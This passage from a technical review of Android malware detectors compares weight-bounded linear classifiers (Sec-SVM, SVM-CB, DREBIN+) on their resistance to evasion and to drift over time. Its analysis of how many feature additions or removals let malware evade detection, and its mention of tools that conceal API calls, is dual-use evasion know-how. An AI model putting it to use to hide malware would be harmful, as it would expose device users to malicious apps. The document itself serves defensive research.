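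Pendlebury's linear detector had resisted much less well after similar training, so a linear detector can evidently learn to withstand known insertions. But its ordinary detection gets worse, because to resist an insertion it has to give up much of the negative weight on the features that the insertion adds, and those weights also helped it recognise real benign apps. After training on REPLICANT's examples, DeepDrebin, by contrast, resisted 93% of REPLICANT's attacks and 83% of the 2020 attack's, and its F1 in the first month was no lower than before.

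Sec-SVM's higher F1 over three years may be a benefit of this training, or it may come from flagging more apps. By the third year, an ordinary detector misses almost all malware, so flagging more apps can raise F1 even if it also causes many more false alarms. Comparing detection rates at a fixed false positive rate would show whether the detector had improved.

This kind of training also has to continue as apps change. Ordinary monthly retraining gradually undid the protection, raising a fixed REPLICANT attacker's success rate, averaged over all seven types of detector, from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding newly modified malware every month kept the rate at 0.6%. The F1 was then 49.0%, compared with 49.8% for ordinary retraining alone. But that attacker never adapted to the retrained detectors or obtained new code. In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors on only half of the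 fragments. REPLICANT succeeded against 8.7% of the malware when limited to the same half, and against 91.3% when it could use all the fragments.

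## Setting different bounds for different features

In Herzog and colleagues' tests, Sec-SVM's weights could range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the strongest attackers only had to add code to hide all the malware it had caught. Adding code helps an attacker only through features with negative weights. Sec-SVM's training problem has a separate lower and upper bound for each feature, so a designer can tighten the bounds that matter most against the expected attacker and leave the others looser.

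### Limits on adding and on removing

Suppose every weight lies between −L and U. Adding a feature lowers the score by at most L, and removing one lowers it by at most U. An attacker who adds a features and removes r features can therefore evade detection only if

$$aL + rU > f(x)$$

For an app that scores 2, this gives the following minimum numbers of changes:

| Bounds | Additions only | Removals only |
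|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| −0.1 and 0.5 | 21 | 5 |
| −0.02 and 0.5 | 101 | 5 |
| 0 and 0.5 | Impossible | 5 |

An attacker can also combine the two. With bounds of −0.1 and 0.5, three removals and six additions could be enough.

When Demontis and colleagues tuned Sec-SVM, the upper bound was larger than the lower one, so their simulated attacker switched from adding features to removing them. The five features that this attacker added most often to fool the ordinary SVM each occurred in at most 3.5% of malware, so it could add each one to nearly every malicious app. Against Sec-SVM, the main target was a call that reads the name of the phone network, which the attacker could remove only from the 46% of malware that contained it.

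This switch helps the defender if removing features is harder than adding them. It usually is, but the difference has narrowed. Scano and colleagues built software that can conceal API calls, component names and network addresses, usually without breaking the app. But when they attacked a classifier whose weights they knew, they skipped features that would have taken more than five separate changes to remove. A call that appears in dozens of places in the code is therefore harder to hide than one that appears once, although Drebin records both as a 1.

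### Larger weights for features that are hard to remove

Demontis and colleagues suggest allowing larger weights on features that are harder to manipulate. They didn't test this, as their experiments used one pair of bounds for all features.

By Lowd and Meek's measure, hiding an app takes a total effort of more than f(x)/c if each bound is c times the effort of the change it guards against. Here is an example with invented efforts and c = 0.1:

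| Change | Assumed effort | Matching bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adding any feature | 1 | Lower bound of −0.1 |
| Renaming a component | 1 | Upper bound of 0.1 |
| Hiding an API call | 5 | Upper bound of 0.5 |
| Doing without a permission the malware needs | 20 | Upper bound of 2 |

An attacker then needs more than 20 units of effort to hide an app that scores 2, whichever changes they choose. A loose bound permits a large weight, but training will assign one only if the feature separates malware from benign apps well.

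The example uses a single lower bound because adding one feature is about as easy as adding another. Features differ much more in how hard they are to remove, so most of the benefit would come from varying the upper bounds.

The guarantee depends on accurate effort estimates. Suppose a new tool cuts the effort of hiding an API call from 5 to 1. Hiding five calls with weights of 0.5 is enough for the app to evade detection, so the total effort falls from more than 20 to 5. Estimates can become outdated quickly. In 2017, Demontis and colleagues considered component names hard to change automatically, but Scano and colleagues' software now conceals them.

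The effort needed to manipulate a feature also depends on the app. Malware that makes money by sending text messages needs permission to send them, but another malicious app may request the same permission and never use it. A feature has the same bound in every app, so a cautious designer would have to set it for the malware that can most easily do without the feature. Demontis and colleagues conclude that treating all features as equally robust may be better in practice, because the features that are difficult to manipulate are so hard to identify.

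Demontis and colleagues' manifest-only version of Sec-SVM was an extreme form of the same idea. It ignored the bytecode, which is like giving every bytecode feature upper and lower bounds of zero. The researchers wanted to know whether malware would be less able to imitate benign apps if the attacker could not remove any of the features in use.

The manifest-only version detected clearly less unmodified malware than the full Sec-SVM. It also usually did worse on malware obfuscated with DexGuard, even though DexGuard changes the code and leaves the manifest mostly intact. The full Sec-SVM took 6,990 of its 10,000 features from the bytecode, so the manifest-only version lacked most of those features.

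The features that replaced them were not especially hard to manipulate either. Component names made up 8,904 of the manifest-only version's 10,000 features, and only the experiment's rules, which protected the whole manifest, prevented the simulated attacker from removing them. A fairer test of the proposal would keep all the features, put tight upper bounds on the weights of names and addresses, and allow larger weights on permissions and on calls that the malware needs.

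Permissions are not inherently safe from manipulation. *DMLDroid* (2025) tested a detector that used only permissions and intents, and its recall fell to 4.65% under changes aimed at those features. Adding another source of evidence did not always help, and one combined detector had an F1 of only 1.85% under the same attack. These were not linear detectors with bounded weights, so the results don't show how Sec-SVM would have done, but they are a reason not to trust a whole category of features just because it comes from the manifest.

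### SVM-CB: bounds for features that lose their value

In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) use bounds for a different purpose, to slow the loss of accuracy caused by drift. Their detector, SVM-CB (short for "custom bounds"), limits only the weights of features that are likely to become misleading.

To find these features, they look at how the average malware score changes over time. Let p_j(t) be the share of malware from month t that contains feature j. The average score is then

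$$b+\sum_j w_j\,p_j(t)$$

The weights stay fixed after training, so the average can change only if the shares do. Angioni and colleagues fit a straight line to each feature's monthly shares and call its slope m_j. The average score then changes by roughly the sum of all the products

$$\delta_j = w_j\,m_j$$

per month. They call δ_j the feature's temporal stability, or T-stability. A strongly negative value means that the feature is pulling malware scores down towards the cut-off.

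This can happen in two ways, as these features from their data show:

| Feature | Weight | Monthly change in share of malware | T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address www.google.com | −0.437 | +4.9 points | −0.021 |
| Listening for the installation of an app | 0.703 | −3.2 points | −0.022 |
| Listening for the user becoming active | 0.803 | −2.6 points | −0.021 |

The Google address counts towards a benign classification, but more and more malware contained it. If that trend continued for a year, this feature alone would lower the average malware score by about 0.26. The other two features count towards a malware classification but were becoming less common in malware.

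Angioni and colleagues used 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained on the 2014 apps and tested on each month of the next two years. The ordinary SVM's average score for malware fell below zero after ten months. About 100 of the 465,608 features accounted for most of the expected decline, so SVM-CB bounds the weights of those 100 and leaves the rest unbounded. Training clips the bounded weights after every step, as Sec-SVM training does for all weights. Two versions used bounds of ±0.8 and ±0.2.

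| | Recall at the start | Recall later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 76.4% | 28.8% in month 16, 45.3% in month 21 |
| SVM-CB, ±0.8 | 69.4% | 43.2% in month 22 |
| SVM-CB, ±0.2 | Below 70% | Mostly 50–60%, then 35.8% in month 22 |

SVM-CB began at least six points behind but declined more slowly. The last figures are uncertain because only 81 malicious apps dated from month 22. A detector could raise its recall simply by flagging more apps, so Angioni and colleagues also measured the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 5%. On that measure, both versions overtook the ordinary SVM after about ten months.

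The bounds may not have caused all of this. The training objective for SVM-CB, unlike the ordinary SVM's, has no squared penalty on the weights, and a different program solves it. Of the 20 unstable features whose weights Angioni and colleagues list, only two had a weight above 0.8 in the ordinary SVM, so the looser bound should have changed little. Yet the version with that bound started seven points lower. Running the SVM-CB program without bounds would show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

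A later test covers a much longer period. *TIF* (2025) proposes a training method for neural detectors and compares it with several others, including T-stability bounds on Drebin. All of them trained on apps from 2014. F1 here is an average over the malicious and benign classes, which makes it higher than the F1 for malware alone:

| Test year | Drebin | Drebin with T-stability bounds | Neural network trained with TIF |
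|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.928 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.794 |
| 2019 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.769 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.717 |
| 2025, to June | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.654 |

The bounds lowered F1 in each of the first four years and raised it in every year after that. The linear detector was ten points behind the neural network in 2015 but matched it by 2021. *TIF* attributes the early loss to favoring stability over usefulness. The bounds restrain unstable features that still work well at first, and they don't strengthen combinations of stable ones.

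In this test, an operator who retrained every year would therefore have lost accuracy and never reached the years in which the bounds helped. In Angioni and colleagues' data, the bounds helped within a year, so the delay before they help evidently varies a lot. T-stability bounds make the most sense for a detector that will go a long time without updates, such as one on phones that rarely receive them.

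SVM-CB does not defend against evasion, because an attacker can use any of the features it leaves unbounded, and a feature whose frequency has been steady for years may be easy to add. In the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, which *DeepTrust* describes, SVM-CB finished behind Sec-SVM in the test against changes to the feature vector.

Angioni and colleagues suggest that malware authors were adding addresses such as Google's to make their apps look benign. If so, bounding unstable features would also weaken an evasion technique already in use. But malware may contain such addresses for ordinary reasons, for example because its authors copied a legitimate app, and the data are consistent with both explanations. A designer who wants protection against both drift and evasion could give each feature the tighter of two bounds, one based on its T-stability and the other on how hard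 it is to change. The training program would need no other change.

### A lower bound of zero

If the lower bound is zero, no weight can be negative. Let A be the set of features that an attacker adds to an app. The new score is

$$f(x') = f(x)+\sum_{k\in A} w_k \;\ge\; f(x)$$

The detector is then monotone, meaning that adding features can never lower an app's score, no matter how many are added or whether the attacker knows every weight. This also solves the problem of code insertions that add many features at once, because none of those features can lower the score.

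Herzog and colleagues tested such a detector, DREBIN+, with bounds of 0 and 2. The table compares it with the other two linear detectors over the same 30 months:

| | Drebin | Sec-SVM | DREBIN+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight bounds | None | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 |
| F1 without an attack | 30.5% | 26.9% | 23.6% |
| Success of the informed random attack | 97.0% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Success with perfect knowledge | 100% | 100% | 0% |
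| F1 with perfect knowledge | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

DREBIN+ has an F1 of 23.6%, which is 3.3 points lower than Sec-SVM's and 6.9 points lower than Drebin's. If false alarms stay the same, Sec-SVM's F1 falls to that level once about 14% of the malware it would have caught evades detection. For Drebin, the share is about 26%. An operator who expects more evasion than that would get a higher F1 from DREBIN+, as long as attackers only add features.

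But 23.6% is still a poor result, not far above the 17% a program would get from flagging every app. DREBIN+'s confidence also predicted its mistakes less well, which matters for monthly retraining. Its E-AURC was 9.5, against 5.2 for the other two (lower is better).

### Why the detector loses benign evidence

A string that is more common in benign apps would normally get a negative weight. With a lower bound of zero, training keeps resetting that weight to zero, so the string no longer affects the score. Only the bias can then lower the score, so it must be negative, and the detector flags an app when the weights of its suspicious features add up to more than the bias subtracts.

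Suppose the bias is −3, and a legitimate messaging app has the same suspicious features as a malicious app, with weights that add up to 4. Both apps score 1. The messaging app also contains ten strings that are typical of legitimate software. Negative weights on those strings could bring the app's score below zero, but DREBIN+ doesn't allow them. Training can get the messaging app classified as legitimate only by reducing the weights of the features that the two apps share, which lowers the malware's score just as much.

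If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of the malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings and 3% with all strings. A monotone detector can still catch such a malicious app by accepting at least one false alarm, so the problem is serious only if many benign apps contain all of the malicious app's features.

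A larger vocabulary raised the F1 of the other monotone detectors Herzog and colleagues tried, but lowered DREBIN+'s from 23.6% to 20.4%. This may be because a large benign app can contain hundreds of slightly suspicious strings, whose small positive weights add up with no negative weights to offset them. Their own monotone detector avoids this by using the strongest evidence instead of a sum, and it reached an F1 of 38.4%. Much of DREBIN+'s weakness therefore seems to come from combining monotonicity with a linear score.

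A designer could also try a lower bound between −0.5 and zero. With a bound of −0.02, benign strings can still lower an app's score, but an attacker needs to add at least 101 features to hide an app that scores 2. If each code insertion adds 19 features, that takes at least six insertions. This wouldn't stop an automated attacker who can make 100 insertions. It might stop one who has to keep the changes small, and it would probably lose less benign evidence than a bound of zero. Herzog and colleagues report attacks on bounded linear detectors only for lower bounds of −0.5 and zero, so the benefits and drawbacks of a −0.02 bound are unknown.

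### Removal remains possible

A lower bound of zero gives no protection against an attacker who removes or hides suspicious features. For example, renaming a component replaces one string with another, and removing the old string can lower the score even though adding the new one cannot.

DREBIN+ may even be more vulnerable to feature removal than Sec-SVM, because its upper bound is four times as high. Removing a single feature can lower the score by up to 2, which could let an app that scores 1 evade detection. With an upper bound of 0.5, the attacker would need to remove at least three features. Herzog and colleagues tested only additions, and they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. However, Scano and colleagues' results suggest that attackers can already do this for some features.

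Tightening the upper bound would make it harder to evade detection by removing features, but it conflicts with the negative bias that a monotone detector needs. With a bias of −3, an app can reach a score of 1 with two features if the upper bound is 2, but needs at least eight if the bound is 0.5. Malware with few suspicious features would then escape detection without any attack. This may be why Herzog and colleagues chose 2 after considering upper bounds from 0.5 to 8, since their tuning looked only at F1 on unmodified apps. A designer who expects attackers to remove features should include removals in the tuning, as Demontis and colleagues did for Sec-SVM.
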